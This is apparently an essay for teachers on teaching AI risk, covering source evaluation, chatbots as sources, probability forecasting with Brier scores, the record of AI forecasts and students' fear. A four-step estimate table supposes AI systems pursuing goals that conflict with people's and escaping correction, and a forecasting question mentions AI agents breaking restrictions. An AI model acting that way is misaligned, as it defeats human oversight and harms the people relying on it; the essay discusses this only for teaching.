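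Part of the added doubt may come from how researchers design these experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that doubt can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. It also cites a recent analysis of many studies, which found that warning people about manipulation techniques beforehand helped them tell true from false. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that a well-known game based on this method helped people distinguish true headlines from fake ones.

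The point about study design also applies to worksheets. If eight of the ten sources on a worksheet are unsound, a student who rejects all ten scores 80 percent without looking anything up. A teacher can use equal numbers of sound and unsound sources and count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a student who rejects four sound sources needs different help from one who accepts four unsound ones.

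Specific advice may also be less likely than general warnings to make students distrust reliable sources. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about particular visual flaws helped people detect AI-generated images without making them distrust real ones. By analogy, telling students to "find out who paid for this" should be safer than telling them "don't believe what you read about AI", although nobody has compared the two in a class on AI risk.

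### One reassuring headline, traced

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) seems to have solved the problem that Hoes and colleagues found. The study makes a good exercise because it is partly about AI and because one half of its appealing title is better supported than the other.

Students can start by asking who did the work. The researchers work in business, information and computer science at Duke University and the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. They report no outside funding and no competing interests, so there is no obvious reason to distrust them.

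To identify the "playbook," the researchers next had an AI model label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, then sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and appeals to fear. They turned the results into a briefing, with a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses one of these tactics.

The researchers tested the briefing first on a language model and then on 749 American adults. Both rated true and false claims for believability on a seven-point scale. They measured judgment by the difference between the average ratings of the true and false claims.

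| Words in the title | What the researchers found | What the title leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "sharpens judgement" | The language model's gap grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Among people, the gap was 0.23 points larger with the briefing than without it. | The difference among people was small enough to be due to chance. It was larger, 0.42 points, on claims about topics they found unfamiliar. |
| "without breeding cynicism" | People's average rating of true claims was almost the same (5.08 to 5.09) whichever briefing they had. | The participants were adults, and an AI model had written all the false claims. |

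The reassuring claim about cynicism holds up well for these adults. The claim about judgment is true of the software but uncertain for people. On a secondary measure, the briefing raised the chance that someone would rate a true claim above a false one from 76 to 80 percent. That increase was only just statistically significant, and a journalist could accurately report either this result or the main one.

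Guo and colleagues state in their summary, directly below the title, that the average gain was not significant, so a student who reads one more paragraph will learn a result that the headline leaves out. The class can finish by writing a duller headline that the evidence supports, such as "Briefing on persuasion tricks may help adults judge unfamiliar claims."

The reminder may be worth borrowing, and it takes only one sentence. When the researchers gave a second language model the list of tactics, its ratings of true claims fell without the reminder and rose with it. People's ratings of true claims didn't fall with or without the reminder, so it may matter less in a classroom.

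### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Teachers sometimes worry that students will stop listening to experts if told that experts disagree about AI. Osborne and colleagues quote someone who looked online, found "500 different opinions", and was too scared to look further. Grotzer writes in *Learning to Reason about Evidence and Explanations* that when scientists revise a theory, people who think of science as a growing pile of facts may conclude that scientists keep changing their minds.

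Osborne and colleagues, like Kolstø, think that people who learn only settled science at school are unprepared for experts who disagree. If so, uncertainty does most harm when it comes as a surprise, and a teacher can reduce the harm by warning students about it. This is plausible, but Osborne and colleagues didn't test it.

It also matters whether students come to doubt a claim or the people who study it. If a researcher says she is unsure whether people could lose control of AI, students should become less certain about the answer, but they have no reason to trust her less. Hoes and colleagues measured both kinds of doubt. Their materials made people doubt particular true claims but mostly didn't change how much they trusted scientists, journalists or other institutions. This shows that doubt about a claim needn't spread to the people who study it, but the study didn't test statements of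 uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that such statements are harmless.

A teacher should avoid saying only that "experts disagree", because students then have nothing to work with and may give up. She can instead explain what the experts agree on, where they disagree and what evidence would help settle the disagreement. The experiment with the coin-collecting agent is a good example to practise on.

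### Interests and expertise in AI

Osborne and colleagues give students a decision tree for scientific claims. Students first ask whether the source has a conflict of interest. If it does, they are advised to treat much of its information like a paid advertisement. They go on to ask about expertise, reputation and scientific consensus only if there is no conflict.

This order works well for a tobacco company's views on cancer. Nearly every source on AI would fail the first step, so it is better to ask what each source can know and which of its claims to check elsewhere.

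| Source | What it may gain | What it is well placed to know | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Customers, investment, lighter rules | How their models were trained and how they did on internal tests | Which tests or failures they left out |
| Investors | A profit if others share their view | What companies spend and sell | What the systems can do |
| Safety organisations | Donations, attention, influence | Ways in which AI systems might fail | How likely those failures are |
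| Academic critics | Grants, readers, a reputation for independence | Weak methods and harms that companies overlook | Whether the criticism still fits current systems |

An interest can bias a source in a direction students don't expect. A developer may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Students should explain which way they think an interest biases a source and why, instead of just writing "biased".

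Expertise is harder to judge, because even a brilliant scientist may be speaking outside their field. Osborne and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry enlisted a few physicists, famous for their work on the atomic bomb, to question the link between smoking and cancer. The physicists later cast doubt on climate change and acid rain too. They had published nothing in any of these fields, but the public saw them simply as scientists.

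Expertise in building AI models is relevant to some claims about risk but has little to do with others, so it helps to split a claim into parts. Suppose a well-known engineer says that AI will let terrorists make a deadly virus within two years. Developers and outside testers can say what instructions a model will give. Biologists know better whether a beginner could follow them in a laboratory, and people who study terrorism know better whether any group would try. The "two years" is a forecast, so students can ask how the engineer's earlier forecasts turned out.

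The comparison with tobacco is limited because there were real experts on smoking and cancer, and they agreed. No one has a track record on loss of control, because it has never happened, and specialists differ widely in expert surveys. An engineer's opinion is still worth hearing, since she may have seen failures that outsiders haven't, but her reasons should count for more than her job title. Osborne and colleagues also have a useful rule for questions without a consensus, which is to doubt anyone who claims to know. It applies equally to a professor who is certain that AI will stay under control and an activist who is certain that it won't.

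Peer review, in which other experts check a paper before a journal publishes it, filters out some poor work, although the reviewers don't repeat the experiments. Students may want to use it as a shortcut, but it is more useful to ask whether a second team, preferably one with different interests, has obtained the same result.

### Chatbots as sources about AI

Many students will ask a chatbot instead of searching. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a two-hour workshop could make students more demanding when they do. The study included 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom took the workshop. It covered how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong, and students practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, checking the answer and asking again.

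Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, but half of the suggestions left out important information. Students who had taken the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of these poor suggestions, while the others accepted 66.7 percent. When workshop students accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

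The researchers didn't test whether the habits lasted, and they assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI didn't reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Students' ratings of how well they understood these tools didn't predict how well they used them, so teachers should watch how students use the tools instead of asking how confident they feel.

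The workshop didn't cover checking answers against outside sources, which matters most for questions about AI risk. A follow-up question can improve an incomplete explanation of a science problem, but it can't show whether an account of a company's safety record is fair, because both answers come from the same chatbot. The chatbot is also made by one of the companies under discussion, so students should treat its answers about that company much as they would a press release.

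Chatbots can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI system made people believe less misinformation but didn't make them any better at spotting it themselves. So a student who feels convinced after ten minutes with a chatbot has learned little about whether its answer is correct.

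Students can use lateral reading on a chatbot's answer, but they have to look up its claims one at a time instead of looking up a publisher as they would for a website, because the answer may combine many sources or name none. In a 20-minute exercise, half the class can ask a chatbot why people should worry about losing control of AI, and the other half can ask why the worry is exaggerated. Each student underlines the factual claim that the answer depends on most and asks the chatbot for the claim's original source. Then she closes the chat and checks for herself whether the source exists, who wrote it and whether it supports the claim. Pairs from opposite halves can compare what they found, including anything that only one answer mentioned.

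## Teaching students to put numbers on uncertainty

A student can check who wrote a claim about AI and still be unsure whether it is true. If asked how unsure she is, she may say only that something "might happen". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that these words can mean any probability from 10 to 90 percent, so it is hard to show that someone who used them was wrong. If the student instead gives a number, such as "80 percent", for each of many claims, her teacher can check how well her numbers match what happens.

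### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each claim, the student states a probability, p. Once the class knows the answer, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Her score is the average of the squared differences:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose three students judge the same ten claims, six of which prove true, and each student gives every claim the same probability.

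| Stated probability | Penalty on each of the six true claims | Penalty on each of the four false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The student who says 90 percent receives almost no penalty when she is right, but her penalty for the four false claims is so large that she would have scored better by saying 50 percent throughout.

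When the difference is squared, a student can expect the lowest penalty by giving the probability she actually believes. If she thinks a claim is 60 percent likely, she does best by saying 60. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* calls a rule with this property "strictly proper". If a teacher dropped the square to make the arithmetic easier, the same student would do best by saying 100 percent, and the exercise would train her to be overconfident.

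The student who says 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, since 60 percent of her claims prove true, but she hasn't distinguished true claims from false ones. Suppose a fourth student says 80 percent for five of the claims, four of which are true, and 40 percent for the other five, two of which are true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score, 0.20, because he gave higher probabilities to the group with more true claims. Forecasting researchers call the ability to make such distinctions resolution. A class could become well calibrated without it by learning to give the same cautious answer to everything.

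Ten claims are too few to tell students apart reliably. If each claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, eight or more will prove true about one time in six. A student who always says 90 percent then outscores one who always says 60.

Students who look up published scores also need to know that many researchers add the squared errors for "it happens" and "it doesn't happen". This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

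### What an hour of training achieved

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers who competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which began with 2,246 participants and covered 199 questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would cease to be Italy's leader before 2012.

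The researchers randomly assigned people to training or no training, and to working alone or with others. Training in probability took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence.

In the middle weeks of the first year's questions, untrained people working alone scored about 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, trained people working alone about 0.18, and trained people in teams about 0.15. The teams also had extra training in how to criticise each other's reasoning, so discussion may not explain all of their advantage. Over the project's four years, trained forecasters scored between 6 and 12 percent better than untrained ones, although their training never took more than an hour. The training also reduced overconfidence, which *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical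 Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined separately.

This gain is modest but impressive for so little teaching, because it lasted through tournaments of eight or nine months. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past cases (reference classes) were more accurate than the rest, so a teacher with only ten minutes should probably teach that principle.

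Unlike a school class, the participants all had degrees, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they had volunteered to spend months forecasting world politics. Students who have to take part may try less hard.

A simpler method for schools is confidence marking, in which students give a probability with each answer on an ordinary test. The tournament didn't test this. Earlier experiments found that feedback on probability judgments can improve calibration, whereas telling people about their biases does little. But many of those experiments used short sessions and students with little reason to try, so they are weak evidence of what a term of confidence marking would do for fifteen-year-olds. Teachers who want to try the skill themselves can start with the free calibration game mentioned in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a review for the grantmaker Open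 Philanthropy.

### Forecasting and political attitudes

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes also looked at whether forecasting makes people less extreme. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they reason that people often talk about politics as if a policy will bring either triumph or ruin. Someone who has to put a probability on each outcome, and then see how it turned out, may find it harder to keep talking that way.

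According to the forecasting company Good Judgment, people who actively forecast American events in a two-year tournament had less polarised policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. They also described their own politics as more moderate and thought the other side was more moderate. The company sells forecasting services, so it has a reason to publicise this result. Moderate people may also be more willing to keep forecasting for two years.

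Just showing people a range of forecasts seems to do less. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, analysed 518 ordinary participants who predicted figures on subjects such as climate and war. They then saw what they thought were their teammates' forecasts, which were either similar to each other or widely varied. The varied forecasts didn't make people more accurate, and people who saw them changed their predictions less often and rated conservatives less warmly than people who saw similar ones. Everyone in the study made forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasting itself helps. None of this research measured attitudes to AI risk.

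### Whether the skill carries over

The tournament gives some reason to think that forecasting skill carries over to new questions. Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters of the first year into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" beat everyone else by a wide margin on the second year's questions. If their first-year success had been only luck, their results should have fallen back towards the average. Working with other strong forecasters probably helped as well.

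Experience alone helped less. People who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, but people who made more forecasts on each question tended to do better. This suggests asking a class to revisit a question several times instead of answering it only once.

However, those questions were all about politics and economics, and AI has been harder to predict. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. People who predicted Italian politics well did not necessarily predict AI well, and a student who becomes good at AI questions may be no better at judging whether a medicine will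 work. Students should therefore practice on the kind of question the teacher wants them to judge well.

### The record of AI forecasts

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a sensible-sounding opinion about AI can go out of date. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 41.3 percent in November 2026, compared with 17.9 percent for the company's previous version.

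In one snapshot of Manifold's online prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, traders gave about a 33 percent chance to a score of 40 percent or more by the end of 2026. They thought a score between 20 and 30 percent was most likely.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a broader set of questions. It analyses a survey of 421 people, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most expected very rapid progress. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

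| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
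| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The same people forecast too little revenue and too much public concern, so "optimist" and "pessimist" describe their mistakes poorly. Some errors had ordinary causes that students can learn to look for. For example, people extrapolated revenue from a figure that was already several months old, though using a current figure would have reduced the error only partly.

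The median forecaster also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and the company did. That forecast gets a penalty of 0.49, but it wasn't necessarily bad, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

Specialists have made similar underestimates. Late in 2025, a panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14 percent for the best score in 2026 on a difficult programming test, and 33 percent for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The following spring, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human, that AI could complete four times out of five by the end of the year. Their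 median forecasts were about three and a half hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had already reached three hours and six minutes before that survey closed in May.

Other forecasts have been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. By August 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

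The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without stated probabilities, students can't tell from these grades whether the predictions were well calibrated. A hit rate of 48 percent would be excellent calibration if each prediction had been given a 50 percent chance, but terrible if each had been given 90 percent.

The most instructive case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI begins to automate AI research and improves extremely fast. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described. In July, the AI Futures Project raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

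Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This is one measure among several, and their forecast for 2027 has not yet been tested. But a student who dismissed the scenario as hype in February and never looked again would have missed a large change in the evidence.

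### Why nobody can score a probability of extinction

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI risk, one group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent. Students can apply the Brier formula to these numbers, but the result can't show which group judged the risk better.

If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the first group gets a penalty of 0.04 and the second gets almost none. But this outcome would be unsurprising even if 20 percent had been exactly right, because a 20 percent risk fails to happen four times in five. Scoring the first group fairly would require a long series of similar cases, and human extinction can happen only once. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. In either case, the students will have finished school long before the result is known.

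Short-term forecasts are only a partial substitute. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected this later, so a year of results couldn't show which view was right. Two people might even make the same forecast for every AI test score over the next ten years and still disagree about whether people can control very capable systems.

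### A four-step estimate

Some people try to make a large question easier by dividing it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. They have to estimate each probability after the first on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Step, by 2100 | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that plans and acts better than people in most fields | 0.8 | 0.9 |
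| If so, some of these systems pursue goals that seriously conflict with what people want | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| If so, people fail to notice or correct this in time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| If so, the result is extinction or a permanent loss of human control | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students never differ by more than 0.2 on a single step, and a sensible person could hold either view on each. But the second student's answer is nearly four times as high, because the small differences all raise the estimate and compound when the steps are multiplied. Anyone who reports the first answer as "6.0 percent" claims more precision than the method can provide.

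The steps do show which disagreements affect the answer most. If the first student changed only her last number, from 0.3 to 0.5, her answer would rise from 0.06 to 0.10. If she changed only the first, from 0.8 to 0.9, it would rise to about 0.07. She would learn more by reading about whether people could recover from such an event than by arguing about how soon the technology will arrive.

How a student divides the question can also affect the answer. If she splits a step she rated 0.5 into two and cautiously writes 0.5 for both, she halves the total without having learned anything about AI. Students also tend to forget the word "if". A student who thinks AI is unlikely ever to have dangerous goals may give the third step a low number for that reason, even though that step assumes such systems already exist. The table also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as someone using AI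 to start a pandemic. The product can be too low or too high.

### Whether to ask students for such numbers

The best reason to ask students for a number is that words can hide both agreement and disagreement. Ines might call extinction "a real danger" and Callum might call it "unlikely", when both mean about 5 percent. They agree about the probability but disagree about how much a society should give up to avoid a 5 percent chance of disaster. Without the numbers, they could spend the whole lesson arguing about facts and never find this disagreement about values. A rough number also matters for policy, since a one-in-ten risk justifies measures that a one-in-a-million risk doesn't.

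The case against asking students for these numbers is that they will never find out whether they were wrong, whereas the most effective training methods give people that feedback. A student may repeat the first figure she heard, or become attached to a guess because she has written it down. The newcomers in Soares's Harvard audience became more confident after a single event, and expressing such confidence as a percentage can make it look like knowledge.

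On balance, it seems worth asking older students for these estimates, but only after they have had weeks of practice on questions with known answers. By then they know how often they are wrong when they say they are 90 percent sure. They should give a range instead of a single figure and show their steps, and the teacher should never grade the number itself. A student should also be free to say she can't give one, as long as she can name something that would make her more or less worried.

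### A term of forecasting

The exercise below takes about 15 minutes a week for 12 weeks, plus a full lesson at the start and another at the end. It is modeled on the public survey in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, in which anyone can predict test scores, company revenue and public opinion. Those questions take a year to settle, so a class needs questions that settle sooner. Nobody has tested this version in a school.

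In the first lesson, students put probabilities on ten true-or-false statements from an almanac and work out their Brier scores by hand. The teacher then spends half an hour showing them how to use reference classes, consider why they might be wrong, and change an estimate when they get new information.

From week 2 to week 9, the class gets three new questions a week, each of which will have an answer within three weeks. That makes 24 in all. These examples are for a term that starts in January 2027:

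| Question | How the class settles it | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Will the official Remote Labor Index leaderboard show a score of 45 percent or more on 29 January? | Look at the leaderboard that day | A score that appears only in a company's announcement doesn't count |
| Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI release a new general-purpose model between 18 January and 5 February? | Check the companies' own websites | Whether a small update counts as new |
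| Will any of those three publish a new account of its own AI agents breaking a restriction by 12 February? | Check the same websites | "No" means that nobody published one, not that nothing happened |
| Will the class's chatbot label every country on a map of Africa correctly at its first attempt on 22 January? | Run it in the lesson, while two students check an atlas | The exact request, and which version of the tool |

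Fair questions are hard to write. AI Digest's survey included a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but the company abolished the category during the year, so the question never got an answer. Each question needs a date, a source and a rule for what happens if the source disappears. The teacher should drop any question on which everyone says 99 percent.

Each week goes like this:

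1. Students privately write a probability for each new question, with one similar past case. If the three companies had together released a new model in eight of the last ten three-week periods, for instance, 80 percent would be a good place to start on the second question.
2. Groups of four compare reasons for five minutes, beginning with the two people who are furthest apart.
3. Everyone privately writes a second estimate. They don't have to agree.
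4. Students look again at the questions that are still open, and change an estimate only if they can say what has changed.
5. The class settles any question that is due, and each student scores her first estimate and her last one separately.

Suppose Ines gives the leaderboard question 95 percent because "AI gets better every month". Callum, who is in her group, points out that the question is about what the official leaderboard shows, and that the people who run it may take weeks to add a new model. She drops to 60 percent. If the answer turns out to be no, her penalty is 0.36 instead of 0.90. She may still be right about how fast AI is improving, but she has learned to forecast the question as written.

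The teacher also scores the class's median estimate and an imaginary student who always says 50 percent and therefore scores 0.25. If the real students do no better than that, they probably know less about the subject than they think, or were unlucky.

Marks should depend on students' written reasons, not their scores. Scores on twenty-four questions still depend a lot on chance, and a prize for the lowest score would undermine the incentive to give honest probabilities. A student who wants to finish first out of thirty has a reason to answer 0 or 100 percent even when she is less certain, because coming twentieth is no worse for her than coming fifth.

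In week 12, when every question has an answer, the class pools its final estimates and groups them by probability. If students said "about 80 percent" 90 times, the event should have happened in about 72 of those cases. A chart of the results can look more reliable than it is, because thirty students who made the same forecast about the same model release were all right or wrong together. However many estimates the class made, the chart covers only 24 events.

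Each student then picks her worst forecast and works out whether she misread the question, ignored a past case or was unlucky. She can fill in the four-step table in pencil with that page in front of her.

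## Handling fear and helplessness

A student who fills in the four-step table may calculate a 6 percent chance of disaster. Some students will find the arithmetic interesting, but others will be frightened. The closest research on how lessons like these make students feel is about climate change and nuclear war, not AI risk.

### What young people worry about

In *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, Forrest (2026) reports a July survey of 2,087 teenagers aged 13 to 18. Only 28 percent were worried about AI, and 66 percent weren't. Those who were worried most often named jobs (46 percent) and human creativity (45 percent). Exams and grades were the biggest worry overall.

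Young Americans seem less relaxed, although the surveys asked different age groups different questions. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55 percent of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited. Jobs are a large part of that concern. In *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 73 percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. *AI optimism fades among young adults* (Axios, 2026) reports that they largely expect AI to make human connection scarcer. It also reports that AI causes far fewer job losses than people think.

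Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which 74 percent of school students thought that AI designed to speed up tasks would probably make learning harder. Boston 25 News (2026) reports that 42 percent of young people in the same survey said AI made them anxious and 18 percent said it made them hopeful.

The clearest recent figure on catastrophe comes from American voters of all ages. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them left AI out of their top two political issues. So a student who says "AI will kill us all" may be terrified or may not be very worried. A teacher who opens a unit with extinction may also introduce a fear that most of her class didn't have, while ignoring their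 fear about jobs. She could find out what worries her students by having them answer "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" anonymously on paper.

### Climate anxiety and two kinds of hope

Worry about climate change is much more common. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Brazil, Finland, India and Nigeria. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* reports that 84 percent were at least moderately worried and 59 percent were very or extremely worried. More than 45 percent said these feelings harmed their daily lives, according to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, and distress was greater among people who thought their governments were responding badly. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56 percent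 believed "humanity is doomed", though people can agree with such a vague phrase without expecting extinction.

Such worry isn't in itself an illness. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* notes that intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse people, but that anxiety can also move them to act if they have hope and ways of coping.

The Swedish researcher Maria Ojala distinguishes constructive hope, which rests on the belief that people can do something about a problem, from denial-based hope, which rests on the belief that the problem isn't serious. She surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. People with more constructive hope behaved in more environmentally friendly ways, even after she controlled for values, knowledge, gender and social influences. People with more denial-based hope behaved in less environmentally friendly ways. The survey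 data can't show whether hope led people to act or acting made them hopeful.

This distinction needs some adjustment for AI. Someone who is calm because she thinks the planet isn't warming is wrong about the science. But a student who is calm about loss of control because she has read Narayanan and Kapoor and finds them convincing isn't in denial, since some experts agree with her. Another student may be just as calm because "it's all marketing", without having considered the arguments. Teachers can't tell these two students apart by how they feel, so they should ask for their reasons.

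### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that warns that harm will follow unless people do what it recommends. According to several theories, listeners first judge the threat, then ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Statements that answer these last two questions are called efficacy statements. The warning "Smoking causes cancer" contains no efficacy statements, but adding "quitting lowers your risk" and "this phone line can help you quit" gives it two.

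*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect was 0.43 with efficacy statements and 0.21 without them. Messages that depicted a lot of fear worked no better than those that depicted a moderate amount, although only 21 samples tested this. The paper found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

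The role of efficacy statements is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because they compare different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Most of the messages were about health, where experts often know what people should do. Loss of control of AI has no equivalent of a vaccine, and experts disagree about which policies would help.

A more basic problem is that Tannenbaum and colleagues measured persuasion. They counted a message as effective if people moved towards its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was wise. A frightening talk that ended with a petition for a ban might work very well by this measure, and so might one about patients dying for lack of AI-designed medicines that ended with a petition against regulation. Teachers of AI risk want students to judge both petitions. They can still learn from the research that adding more fear doesn't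 help even a campaigner, and that people respond better to a danger when they can see something to do about it.

### What lessons on nuclear war did

The organised effort to teach American high schoolers about nuclear war began with a UNESCO congress in Paris in June 1980, according to Education Week's *Course Developers Aim for Balanced Approach* (1982). Many students were already afraid. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, reports that the share of American boys in their last year of school who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 percent in 1976 to 31 percent in 1982. Young people mostly learned about the threat from the media and seldom discussed it with their parents.

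The students most worried about nuclear war weren't the most helpless. In a survey of 913 Californian students that Beardslee reviews, those who worried most had better self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, students who felt afraid every day were more likely to think they had some political influence, while those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. These correlations don't show that fear helps students. No study had found that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric harm, but no large study had looked for it.

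*Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986) comes closest to a test of teaching. It followed classes of mostly 12-year-olds in Burnaby, Canada, through ten 40-minute lessons on conflict, Soviet children, nuclear weapons and peacemaking. The task in the last lesson was to choose an action for peace and plan it. These classes and similar ones that didn't take the unit answered the same questionnaires.

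The taught students became slightly more anxious but stayed well within the normal range. The share who named war among their three greatest fears rose from 63 to 81 percent, while it barely changed in the other classes. But the taught students also came to believe more strongly that they could help prevent a war. Both groups started at 9.8 points on the scale measuring this belief, and the taught students' score rose to 11.1 while the others' fell to 8.9.

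The main analysis covered only 138 students, and the teachers had volunteered, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the teachers thought their students had become less anxious, while the questionnaires showed the opposite. A class can look cheerful while some students are more worried than before, so it is better to ask them privately.

### Will frank lessons frighten children?

Schell recounts the objection, raised in the 1980s, that nuclear education created the anxiety it was supposed to relieve. Three of the ten teachers who had volunteered for her study dropped out because their principals gave in to opposition from parents. The usual reply is that children already know about the danger. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* argues that adults can't shield children from the subject and shouldn't try, since children have a right to know about issues that will affect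 their future. Beardslee adds that young people shouldn't be alone with their fears, and that partial accounts, such as news items, may frighten them more than a full one.

This reply is strong for climate change and nuclear war, which most of the students in these surveys already feared. It is weaker for AI, because most British teenagers say they aren't worried about it. Some students will first hear about loss of control in the lesson itself. They would probably come across it later anyway, perhaps in a video with no teacher to answer questions, and the Burnaby results suggest that a careful unit raises anxiety only a little. These are good reasons to teach older students frankly, but not to raise extinction with nine-year-olds who haven't asked about it.

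### Does compulsory hope distort the evidence?

Schell concluded that peace education should instil hope and a sense of control. But a 12-year-old in Burnaby had almost no control over nuclear weapons, so students who gained a sense of control may have come away with a less accurate view of their influence. A teacher of AI risk who ends every lesson with "but together we can fix it" likewise makes a forecast without evidence, and students who notice may trust her less about everything else.

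Some climate activists reject hope for a different reason: they think it makes people passive. Stålhammar, who studied hope among university students, replies that this criticism is aimed at blind optimism and that constructive hope keeps people engaged. This reply addresses the activists' objection, but not the worry about evidence. Ojala comes closer to addressing that worry, because she wants hope to begin by acknowledging what is bad and warns teachers against drifting into therapy or indoctrination.

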